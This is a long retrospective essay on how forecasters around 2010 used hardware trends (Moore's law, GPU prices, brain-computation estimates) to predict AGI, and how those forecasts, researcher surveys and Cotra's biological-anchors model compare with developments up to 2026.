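A computer with enough arithmetic speed, memory and bandwidth still needs a program, and in 2010 nobody had one for AGI. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) laid out the usual "hardware argument". According to this argument, Moore's law will make human-level processors cheap by, for example, 2040, human-level AI will follow within 30 years, and by 2070 it will cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better ones. Sandberg thought the hardware forecast was pretty plausible. Critics such as the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher David Chalmers usually attacked the claim that AI would follow from cheap hardware, because people can own a fast computer without knowing how to program it.

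This version allows up to 30 years between the hardware and the AI. Anyone who expected AGI within a few years of 2010 had to assume a much shorter gap.

### Whether only the software was missing

According to Hall, Marvin Minsky thought existing computers were already adequate. A commenter on LessWrong took a similar view in 2010 and estimated the cost, after somebody asked why the site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, considered current hardware sufficient for AI. The commenter scaled up from the retina, as Moravec had, and added that specialised chips give about ten times more computing per dollar. The commenter estimated that, given the software, a manufacturer could build 100 human-comparable machines for less than $1 million each, and that the price would soon fall below $100,000. A year earlier, Hall had reached a figure of $25,000 to $250,000 by much the same method, so the two estimates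 do little to confirm each other.

The claim that hardware is sufficient is weaker support for an early AGI date than it seems. Ed Porter recalled that in 1969 Minsky was predicting that AI running on the minicomputers of the time would overtake people within several years. If those machines were good enough, software had been the only obstacle for 40 years, and the arrival of GPUs was no reason to expect a solution soon. A forecaster who argues for an early date from new hardware therefore has to hold that the old hardware was inadequate.

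In June 2008, when members of the AGI list were discussing the $33,000 and $850,000 systems, Porter wrote that human-level thinking requires many terabytes of memory and a computer that can access large parts of it several times a second. Porter argued that past failures proved little because no AI researcher had ever had such a machine. Porter expected very rapid progress within 10 or 20 years if several teams got computers of the kind that then cost several million dollars. Such computers had cost 20 to 30 times as much a decade earlier.

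This is a fair answer to people who cite AI's history of broken promises. But if nobody has tried adequate hardware, that history doesn't support an early date for AGI either.

Richard Loosemore, another member of the list, asked how Porter had arrived at a figure in the terabytes, and whether Porter had ever estimated the number of concepts in a human brain or the number of experiences in a lifetime. Loosemore suspected the figure was a hunch, and complained that people had been making the same promise on the same grounds every year since 1970.

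The estimate Loosemore wanted depends on how much the program keeps from each experience. Someone who stores one experience per waking second for 20 years has about 420 million of them. At 10 kilobytes each, they take up about 4 terabytes, slightly more than the memory of Porter's $850,000 cluster. At a megabyte each, they take up 420 terabytes, more than Jaguar had. What to keep is a software decision, and nobody has designed the program yet, so any estimate of the hardware it needs is partly a guess about its design.

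Porter also thought the software was further along than Loosemore did, and claimed to have reasonably good explanations of how to perform almost all of the mind's functions. His examples were an object-recognition system by Thomas Serre and Tomaso Poggio, a program by Robert Hecht-Nielsen that wrote a plausible next sentence after reading a large amount of text, and Geoffrey Hinton's method for training neural networks with several layers. Loosemore replied that recognising objects was very different from learning to use abstract concepts. He was right in 2008, but Porter chose his examples well, since today's language models are many-layered neural networks that learn from text. Porter admitted not knowing how to make all the parts work together automatically, which was a large part of the problem.

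### Years of experience

Matt Mahoney treated training data as a separate requirement. In the SL4 discussion of Jaguar, Luke suggested getting the data to train a simulated brain by recording a million neurons for a few hours, preferably where the brain connects with the rest of the body. Mahoney asked how that could be enough when a human brain needs years of such data.

The shortfall is large. At 10 bits per second for each neuron, the low end of the range Mahoney used for nerve fibres, a million neurons produce about 13 gigabytes in three hours. Ten years of waking experience would produce about 260 terabytes at the same rate, nearly 20,000 times as much. Nobody had these recordings, and a faster processor would not have produced them. Storage was sufficient, since Jaguar's disks held 10,000 terabytes.

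Learning also changes how much hardware is enough. If a program learns no more efficiently than a brain, a computer that exactly matches the brain's speed takes ten years to learn from ten years of experience. Researchers seldom get a design right the first time. Suppose they want to test 100 designs in a year, each with ten years of experience:

100 designs × 10 years of experience ÷ 1 year = 1,000 brain-equivalents

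The usual calculation includes nothing for failed attempts. If they multiplied the computing needed by 1,000, that would add ten doublings, or 15 years at 18 months each. It would also raise Hall's price from that of a car or a house to between $25 million and $250 million. The factor of 1,000 is only an illustration, since researchers could save a great deal by abandoning bad designs early.

### Faster computers as a help to programmers

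In *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI*, a 2012 post on LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute called "Moore's Law hence AI!" the weakest argument in favour. One of his examples was the writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 predicted greater-than-human intelligence within 30 years, based largely on the trend in hardware. Armstrong complained that forecasters who relied on hardware trends rarely tried to show why a computer with the speed or memory of a brain would suddenly become an AI.

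Some readers thought he was too dismissive. In the comments on *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI*, one argued that if computers had never improved on their 1970s level, even the most efficient algorithms for human-level AI might be too slow to experiment with. Another quoted Legg's argument that faster computers help the search for algorithms and make inefficient ones usable. A sceptic called this trivially true and asked what anyone learned from it, except that AGI was closer than yesterday.

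Faster hardware helps more when researchers already have a method that nearly works. Cireşan and colleagues, for example, beat the record for recognising digits by running an old training method on a faster chip.

Computing power helps far less when nobody knows where to search for a solution. One commenter argued that AGI algorithms already existed and only needed fast enough computers, citing AIXItl, a theoretical design that considers every possible program up to a chosen length. Each extra bit doubles the number of programs, so doubling a computer's speed extends the search by only one bit. Thirty years of Moore's law, or 20 doublings, would add 20 bits, which is less than three characters of text. Another commenter doubted that the visible universe contained enough computing power for such a method.

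At a conference in October 2010, Sandberg and Carl Shulman presented evidence on how much hardware had helped artificial intelligence. They found a real link between better hardware and progress in AI, though it was weak in many fields. Faster computers had brought large improvements in chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often brought larger ones. Since 1970, computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

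Sandberg suggested that AI depends on rare ideas that have to come one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten. By Amdahl's law, if researchers spend half their time waiting for results and half working out what to try next, infinitely fast computers would only double their pace. Another LessWrong commenter had used every available cycle on a supercomputer for research on factory scheduling, but believed that the paper would have been practically the same with an old 286 PC.

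Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster to rely on hardware trends, agreed that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar bought doubled every year. At those rates, after ten years a dollar buys 1,000 times as much computing power, and programmers are about three times as productive. He based the productivity estimate on his own teams, in which three or four people could do in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people a year or longer. This evidence concerns programs that people already know how to write, and inventing an unknown algorithm may not speed up at the same rate, or at all.

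### Hardware overhang

If software is slow to arrive, hardware keeps improving in the meantime. The first AGI could then start on computers far more powerful than it needs. With a steady doubling time, the number of copies that the best machine could run at once is:

copies = 2^(years of delay ÷ doubling time)

Here the delay starts when the best machine can first run one copy. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a delay of ten years gives about 100 copies, 20 years about 10,000 and 30 years about a million. Developers could instead use the spare capacity to run fewer copies faster, or a larger version.

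Sandberg concluded from this that optimists about software should expect AGI early, on machines that can barely run it, with later progress limited by how fast people could add hardware, while pessimists should expect it late and very suddenly. He thought it was hard to argue coherently that AGI would come late but change the world gradually. He considered the late and sudden case more dangerous, because societies would have little time to prepare and the first developers would be tempted to cut corners on safety. Deliberately slowing Moore's law would reduce the hardware overhang, but he doubted anyone would want to do that.

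Whether an overhang already existed in 2010 depended on the estimate of the brain's computation. Tianhe-1A was 26 times faster than a brain on Moravec's estimate, but nearly 400 times too slow on Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for spiking neurons.

The overhang prediction is also hard to reconcile with Legg's point about inefficient algorithms. The formula assumes that the first successful program uses computing power about as efficiently as the brain does. But if faster machines help by making inefficient programs workable, the first program to succeed will probably be inefficient and use all the computing power its developers can afford. *The first AI probably won't be very smart*, another LessWrong post, makes this argument and concludes that an intelligence explosion would take years and probably decades rather than a weekend.

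Some overhang could still appear later, once people or the AI itself found better algorithms. LessWrong's *Computing overhang* defines the term as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. On this definition, the overhang depends on how inefficient the old algorithms were, not on when hardware first matched a brain.

### The record of earlier predictions

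Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They distinguished "grind" (hard work and money) from insight. People can forecast grind fairly well. Moore's law is an example, since it averages the efforts of many engineers. Insight is much harder to forecast. Mathematicians rarely predicted when somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open in 2012, although they at least knew exactly what they had to prove.

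A forecast that AI will arrive when computers reach the power of the brain assumes that AI requires only sustained work and no new insights. Armstrong and Sotala accepted such a forecast only if the forecaster had shown this assumption to be true, and wrote that "that step is often absent". They thought Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for whole brain emulation made the case convincingly. Of the forecasters who used GPU figures, Özkural came closest to meeting this standard, because his fallback plan was to copy brains, but he did not show that neuroscientists would be ready to do so by 2023.

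There are also general reasons to distrust experts on this subject. According to Armstrong and Sotala, experts tend to do well when they get quick feedback on their predictions, and people who predict AGI almost never get it. The predictions in the database often differed from one another by 50 years. Forecasters most commonly predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were writing.

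Their best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a column in the spreadsheet that recorded how each prediction had been justified, which they had apparently misread as recording who was an expert. Moravec and Kurzweil appear on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with Grace, and Armstrong supplied a new breakdown:

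| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The data are sparse, but AGI researchers' forecasts look much more like those of futurists than those of other AI researchers. AGI researchers may have known something their colleagues did not, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it. Hall and Legg both gave dates in the popular range, but Legg had kept his at 2025 for a decade rather than pushing it back.

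### What the surveys found

Several people surveyed researchers in this period. For *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) questioned 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in March 2009. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students. The rest came mostly from companies and independent research organisations, and one was a patent attorney. All but four were actively doing AI research.

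The participants gave dates for four milestones: passing the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to be taken for a human), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing humans. For the Turing test, AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives median dates of 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The median date for a 50% chance was 2030 for third-grade work and 2045 for Nobel-quality science.

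A large group of participants was more optimistic than the medians suggest. A blog post with the same title as the magazine article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), reported that 42% of the 21 participants, or about nine people, expected a machine to pass the Turing test within 10 to 20 years.

In January 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom polled people at another machine intelligence conference, in Oxford, and got 35 replies, a response rate of about 41% (*Machine Intelligence Survey*, 2011). They asked about machines that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, a stricter test than conversation, and respondents gave later dates. AI Impacts' *A summary of AI surveys* also lists the Kruel interviews, 37 interviews with AI and AGI researchers from 2011 and 2012, in which respondents gave rather earlier dates.

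The largest of these surveys of researchers was *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, for which Müller and Bostrom (2016) collected 170 responses from four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

| Group | Responses | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, Turing test | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
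| Sandberg and Bostrom | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel interviews | 37 | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom: AGI conferences | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Müller and Bostrom: philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Müller and Bostrom: Greek AI association | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Müller and Bostrom: most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

The typical AGI conference attendee gave human-level AI about a 10% chance by the early 2020s. Arel's estimate of ten years and Legg's of 2025 were optimistic even for their own field. But a 10% chance within about ten years is not negligible, and few respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey ruled human-level AI out. Only 4.1% answered "never" when asked for the year with a 50% chance, and 16.5% when asked for the year with a 90% chance.

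### Who answered

The respondents were not typical AI researchers. AI Impacts thought the AGI-09 participants were probably highly selected for optimism, because people who expect human-level AI only in the distant future have little reason to attend a conference about building it. Their answers were not anonymous, and nobody knows how many people declined to take part.

Müller and Bostrom's sample was broader but uneven. Two of the groups came from conferences they had organised or hosted. The response rate was 65% among AGI attendees, 29% among the most-cited authors and 10% in the Greek association, so AGI attendees made up a fifth of the people invited but 42% of the responses. This helps explain why the overall median for a 50% chance was 2040, while the medians for the other three groups were 2048 to 2050. Some people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom counted them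 in each.

Answers were very different at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the field's 50th anniversary, where 123 people answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% chose more than 50 years, 41% chose never, and only 7% expected it within 25 years. The audience included many prominent AI researchers, as well as graduate students and a few theorists.

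Another question at AI@50 was when scientists would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. For people who hoped to copy the missing software from the brain, this was close to asking whether it would come soon. Of 89 people, 6% believed scientists already had that understanding, and another 22% expected it within 25 years. The other 72% said 50 years, 100 years or more, or never.

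### Money and hardware in the surveys

Ben Goertzel, who helped to start the AGI conferences and the OpenCog project, thought the arrival date of AGI depended mainly on effort and funding. He called an essay on the subject *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*. He also helped to run the AGI-09 survey, which tested part of this view by having participants estimate how $100 billion a year for AGI research would change the dates. According to AI Impacts, the funding changed their estimates by only a few years, although because of a typing error, some participants read $1 billion instead.

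*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal article on the survey, reported that the experts were especially sceptical of concentrating money on a few approaches. Several feared that researchers would become administrators, or recalled Japan's well-funded but unsuccessful Fifth Generation project. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Goertzel and colleagues took the experts to be sincere because they had nothing to gain by playing down the value of funding.

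These answers also provide some indirect evidence about hardware. At Hall's price of $2,500 per teraflop, $100 billion buys a peak speed of 4 × 10^19 FLOPS, enough for 4,000 brains at 10^16 each. Respondents who believed a lack of computing power was holding AGI back should therefore have given much earlier dates with that funding. The respondents didn't, so most of them probably saw the obstacle elsewhere. But someone who agreed with Legg that hardware was no longer the issue would have answered the same way as someone who thought hardware had never mattered much.

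None of the surveys asked whether existing computers were powerful enough for AGI, or whether GPUs had brought it closer. According to AI Impacts, the AGI-09 survey mentioned hardware only when it asked whether AGI would require quantum computing or hypercomputing, a theoretical kind of computing that ordinary machines cannot do. Sandberg and Bostrom did not ask about hardware, but they asked people to name a milestone after which human-level AI would follow within five years. Most of the 24 answers they printed involved animal brains, children's abilities or advances in software. Only one mentioned ordinary computers, and its milestone was an exaflop per dollar. At that price, a computer that met Moravec's estimate for the brain would cost a hundredth of a cent. If the computing power available per dollar doubled every 18 months, starting from the $500 graphics cards of 2009, it would take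 about 42 years to reach that level.

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents what might contribute most to human-level AI, letting them choose as many items from a list as they liked. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 47.9%. Faster computing hardware got 37.3%, close to neural networks at 39.6% and large datasets at 35.5%. Respondents' choices had no relevant correlation with the dates they gave, so those who chose hardware did not expect AI noticeably sooner or later than the rest. The computer scientist Bart Selman, one of the respondents, wrote in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* that big data, growing processing power and AI techniques together seemed to be speeding up the field.

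These results do not show whether researchers as a group accepted the hardware argument or thought it fragile. Its known critics spoke for themselves: Loosemore on a mailing list, Armstrong and Sotala in a paper, and those cited by Sandberg in their own writings. They objected that the argument skipped a step between fast computers and intelligent ones. Intel's engineers and others argued separately, without reference to AGI, about whether GPU benchmarks had been misapplied.

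## What happened as computing power grew

Between 2012 and December 2026, computers passed several of the speeds forecasters had named around 2010, and AI programs gained many abilities that no program had then. Hall and Legg had both expected cheaper computing and better AI to arrive together. It is much harder to say how far cheaper computing caused the improvement in AI.

### When hardware passed the thresholds

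Chip makers have changed which operations they count in their speed ratings since 2009. The graphics cards in the old forecasts were rated in single precision (32-bit). Newer chips also have circuits for 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, which is much faster and accurate enough for most neural networks. The table therefore uses single precision for graphics cards and 64-bit arithmetic for LINPACK. Prices are list prices for the card alone, like Hall's $500.

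| Threshold | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 FLOPS for $1,000 | Hall in 2007: around 2020 | September 2020: NVIDIA's RTX 3080, 30 teraflops, $699 |
| 10^14 FLOPS for $1,000 | Moravec in 1998: the 2020s | January 2025: RTX 5090, 105 teraflops, but at $1,999 |
| 10^15 FLOPS in ordinary desktops | Legg in 2009: early 2020s | not reached |
| 10^18 FLOPS on LINPACK | Legg in 2009: by 2020 | June 2022: Frontier at Oak Ridge, 1.1 exaflops |
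| 10^20 FLOPS on LINPACK | Legg in 2009: before 2030 | 2.2 exaflops in November 2026 |

In 16-bit arithmetic, a single card passed 10^14 operations per second much earlier. NVIDIA's Titan V, released in December 2017 for $2,999, had a peak speed of 110 teraflops.

The date Hall gave in 2007 for a $1,000 machine was almost exactly right. At his rate of progress, the graphics cards that surprised him in 2009 moved that date to the end of 2012, but they turned out to be a poor reason to change it. A dollar bought 4 gigaflops in 2009 and 43 in 2020, an 11-fold gain, while Hall's rate implied a gain of nearly 700-fold. GPUs had put computing ahead of its trend, and prices then improved slowly while the trend caught up, so extending the old rate from the higher level counted the same progress twice.

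Moravec's 1998 date has also held up better than his 2009 revision. Grace (2015) found that hardware prices at the time were in line with his original estimates, and in the mid-2020s the RTX 5090 reached 10^14 FLOPS at twice the price he had forecast.

Supercomputers reached 10^18 FLOPS about 18 months later than Legg forecast. At the end of 2020 the record was 0.44 exaflops, held by Japan's Fugaku. His forecast of 10^20 looks much worse. The record took four years to double from Frontier's 1.1 exaflops, and it would now have to double about every seven months to reach 10^20 before 2030. The result again depends on the numerical precision used. In 2024 the AI company xAI opened a data centre with about 100,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which have a combined 16-bit peak of 10^20 FLOPS.

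In 2017, it was still uncertain whether hardware had matched the brain. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline*, published that year, gave a 30% chance that machines could already match the brain's computation for what a brain costs to run, a 45% chance that they would first do so between then and 2040, and a 25% chance that it would take longer.

### Large neural networks on GPUs

GPUs let researchers train neural networks that had taken too long to train before. The best-known demonstration came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their network, now known as AlexNet, failed to include the right category among its five best guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

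AlexNet had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 cards, the model on which Özkural based his forecast. It required about 5 × 10^17 operations, so the cards ran at roughly a third of their peak speed, ten times the efficiency of Cireşan and colleagues' digit-recognition program. The quad-core CPU in Intel's study would have taken more than five months at the same fraction of its peak. A group could have waited that long for one result, but finding a good design takes many runs.

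Krizhevsky and colleagues relied on more than hardware. They used a simple type of unit that learns quickly, and they switched off random units during training to keep the network from memorising the photographs. The photographs came from a hand-labelled collection first presented in 2009. In their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky and colleagues expected faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone to improve the results.

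The hardware-based arguments proved a better guide to the next decade than most forecasts. Researchers trained larger networks on GPUs to recognise speech, play games and translate, and then to predict the next word of a text. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The training used about 3 × 10^23 operations, about 600,000 times as many as AlexNet's.

### The computation needed for training

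The formula used around 2010 leaves out training compute, the total number of operations spent in teaching a program. For a person, a rough equivalent is everything the brain computes while growing up and learning a profession. At 10^15 operations per second for 30 years:

10^15 × 9.5 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 10^24 operations

Roadrunner, at one petaflop, would have needed the same 30 years. To finish in 100 days, a computer needs 1.2 × 10^17 FLOPS. Oak Ridge's Summit was the first to reach that speed on LINPACK, in June 2018, ten years after Roadrunner. A forecaster who accepted 10^15 FLOPS for the brain but wanted to train the program within a few months should have put the hardware date at 2018 instead of 2008.

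Recent training runs are larger still. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The table compares the computation used in two training runs with different estimates of the computation a human brain performs in 30 years.

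| Brain estimate, operations per second | Operations in 30 years | GPT-3, in lifetimes | A run of 10^26, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 10^23 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith) | 10^24 | 0.3 | 100 |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil, in Hall's ratings) | 10^25 | 0.03 | 10 |
| 10^18 (Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons) | 10^27 | 0.0003 | 0.1 |
| 10^21 (Dettmers) | 10^30 | 3 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |

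If Moravec was right about the brain, GPT-3 was trained with three human lifetimes' worth of computation, and it was not AGI. Either the brain computes more than he thought, or the networks of 2020 learned less from each operation than a brain does. Independent evidence supports the second explanation, since GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens of text, some 300 times as many as a person is likely to take in by adulthood. Dettmers's estimate is at the other end of the table. Models now do skilled professional work after training with a ten-thousandth of the computation it implies for a lifetime, which makes it hard to believe that such work requires a machine of 10^21 FLOPS.

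GPT-3 also provides a test of Hall's claim that the hardware for AI was "basically here" in 2009. The model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so producing ten tokens a second requires 3.5 × 10^12 FLOPS, which two of Hall's $500 cards could supply at peak speed. But its parameters take up 350 gigabytes. Each card had one gigabyte of memory, so holding them would have required 350 cards costing $175,000, still within Hall's range of $25,000 to $250,000. Training GPT-3 at peak speed would have taken nearly 14 years on those 350 cards and about 300 years on the 16 cards of Hall's hobbyist machine. A rich enthusiast in 2009 could therefore have bought enough computing speed and memory to run a capable language model, but not enough to train one.

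Researchers also need computing power for designs that fail. In 2015 Jacob Cannell, who had earlier proposed building a brain from memristors, estimated the cost of the whole search. He reckoned that it had taken about 40,000 trial designs to get from the first neural networks to good computer vision, and multiplied by roughly 20 to get a million trials for AGI. If each trial gave the program ten years of experience on ten GPUs, the search would take 100 million GPU-years and cost about $100 billion. At a teraflop per GPU, this is 3 × 10^27 operations. xAI's 2024 data centre could perform that many in a year at its 16-bit peak. Cannell's multipliers were guesses, but by 2024 one company had enough computing power for a search that had seemed to need a national effort in 2015.

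### Scoring the forecasts of AGI

The AGI forecasts are harder to score than the hardware forecasts because current AI is superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026), OpenAI published a solution in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, which its AI agents had found in 88 hours.

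Machines have therefore met some of the definitions of AGI in use around 2010 earlier than forecast. The AGI-09 participants' median estimates for when machines would have a 50% chance of reaching each milestone were 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a character. The Navier–Stokes solution is at least comparable to Nobel-quality work, although mathematics has no Nobel Prize.

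A stricter definition gives a different answer. METR's tasks are largely about software, and a 50% success rate would be too low for a person to keep a job. In 2026, Scott Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that AGI had still not been invented and that current forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

Arel's forecast was wrong under any of these definitions. In October 2019, ten years after the 2009 Singularity Summit, the best language models wrote a few coherent paragraphs before their text became incoherent, and the strongest game-playing programs could only play games.

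Legg's forecast is still open. His most likely year, 2025, has passed, but his 90% range runs to 2036. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg also predicted that sceptics would deny that AGI had arrived when it did. This makes the forecast hard to score, because a dispute about whether AGI exists would look the same whether he was right or wrong. If "roughly human level" is read generously, 2025 to 2028 now looks far better than most researchers would have guessed in 2009. Shulman objected that the range was too narrow, and a good result does not show that 90% confidence was justified at the time.

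Hall was partly right in forecasting cheap systems for particular jobs in the 2020s. Driverless taxis opened to the public in Arizona in 2020, but robots that can do general housework have been slower to arrive. As he expected, systems that learn a wide range of skills have cost more. In his Foresight Institute post on early retirement, Hall also expected most AIs to be more intelligent than most people by about 2030, and considerably cheaper, a forecast that is no longer strange.

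His forecast at the end of 2008 that AI would begin to improve itself within a decade was too early. The milestone may have arrived about eight years late. Anthropic's policy defines a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress, compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted an investigation by her colleagues at METR as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. The company said only that it "may imminently" do so.

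Özkural expected GPUs to reach 5 teraflops per watt in 2023, but they fell far short. NVIDIA's best graphics card at the start of that year, the RTX 4090, delivered 0.18 teraflops per watt in single precision. That was 30 times his starting point, but his forecast required an 833-fold gain. Even the H100 reached only about 1.4 teraflops per watt in 16-bit arithmetic. There was also no scanned human brain to run on this hardware.

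### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy turned the old calculation into one about training. Cotra estimated how many operations it would take to train a transformative AI model and when somebody would be able to afford them. To estimate the number of operations, Cotra weighted several "biological anchors". Most of them are based on the computation of the human brain and the assumption that a network of that size has to learn tasks whose results become clear after seconds, weeks or years. Training takes more computation when the wait for feedback is longer. A more extreme anchor is the total computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution.

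For the second question, Cotra combined three trends: the price of computing, the amount companies are willing to spend, and algorithmic progress, which reduces the number of operations needed for a given result. Multiplying the three gives the growth in effective compute. The median forecast was the early 2050s, which Cotra moved up to about 2040 in 2022.

Her approach fixed two of the defects in the older arithmetic by counting training and assuming a growing budget. It still needed an estimate of how much computation intelligence requires, and the anchors for that estimate covered a huge range.

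### Yudkowsky's criticism and the replies

In December 2021, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized all forecasts of this kind, from Moravec's to Cotra's, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), which opens with an imagined argument with Moravec in 1988. Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on the growth of computing power, the growth of knowledge about how to build minds, and how much computing power a given state of knowledge requires. He says that forecasters have a graph only for the first, and that not knowing either of the others is enough to ruin a forecast, however carefully they estimate the brain's operations per second.

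He also argued that people who knew what they were doing could build a human-level mind with less computation than the brain uses. Neurons are slow, so a brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do in a long series of quick steps. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one by taking the steps in turn, but a parallel machine with slow parts often can't imitate a fast serial one. If so, the amount of computation needed isn't fixed by the brain and falls as knowledge improves.

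Yudkowsky's imagined Moravec expects strong AI around 2010, which several readers thought was unfair to the real Moravec. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, traced the date to a passage in Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, which says that if progress continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach the necessary 10 teraops before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. This hardware forecast was too cautious. Virginia Tech built a 10-teraflop machine for $5.2 million in 2003, and a $699 graphics card passed that speed in 2017. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reader, found that Moravec expected in the book that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038. Yudkowsky's main point still holds even with the later date, because Moravec based his date for AI on hardware.

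Carl Shulman made the best case for hardware forecasts. He argued that computing power used for AI has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of people working on AI by only a few, so if progress comes from both, the input that changed most deserves the most attention. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy replied that the stock of algorithms grows even when the number of researchers stays the same, because their discoveries accumulate. She doubted that any reasonable amount of computing power could make the chess algorithms of the 1990s match AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, or make an old-style chatbot compete with GPT-3.

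Mark Xu suggested a way to reconcile the two. Each algorithm makes good use of extra computing power only up to a point, and one benefit of new algorithms is that they raise that point. As an example from chess, Christiano compared the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern one that did not use neural networks. Modern software would have cut the computing cost of winning in 1995 to about a fiftieth, and modern hardware would have cut it to less than a thousandth. Hardware therefore seems to have mattered far more for reaching the 1995 level of play, but software matters far more for reaching the 2015 level, because the old program hardly improves however fast the computer is.

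### What went wrong with the forecast

Five years of data showed that Cotra had underestimated the growth of effective compute. Astral Codex Ten relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who checked the researcher Tom Davidson's later version of the model against figures from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, from a 3.6-fold increase in computation multiplied by a 3.0-fold gain from better algorithms.

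The forecasts were nearly right about spending and prices but far too low on algorithms, which improved by 200% a year instead of the expected 30% or so. At the actual rate, the operations needed for a given result halve in less than eight months, rather than the two years and eight months implied by the forecast. Alexander puts the distance to AGI at twelve powers of ten, which would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold.

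Cotra had admitted to spending the least time on this part. The main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet on the same task with 44 times fewer operations, which meant that the number needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, so Cotra should have assumed faster progress instead.

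With Epoch AI's figures, the corrected model predicts AGI in 2030. Alexander took this as a success for the method, since fixing one or two inputs makes its forecast agree with current opinion. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because AGI has not arrived and current forecasters have looked at many of the same trends.

Alexander's verdict on Yudkowsky was mixed. The new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared, and progress has been smooth enough to measure. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AGI would come before 2050 either way, because people would look for better methods if existing ones were too slow. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that Yudkowsky's point about method stands, since estimating the computation AGI requires was the hard part and Cotra got it seriously wrong. The retrospective evidence mostly concerns the rate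 of growth, and nobody can check the estimate of what AGI requires until somebody builds it.

### Cannell's model

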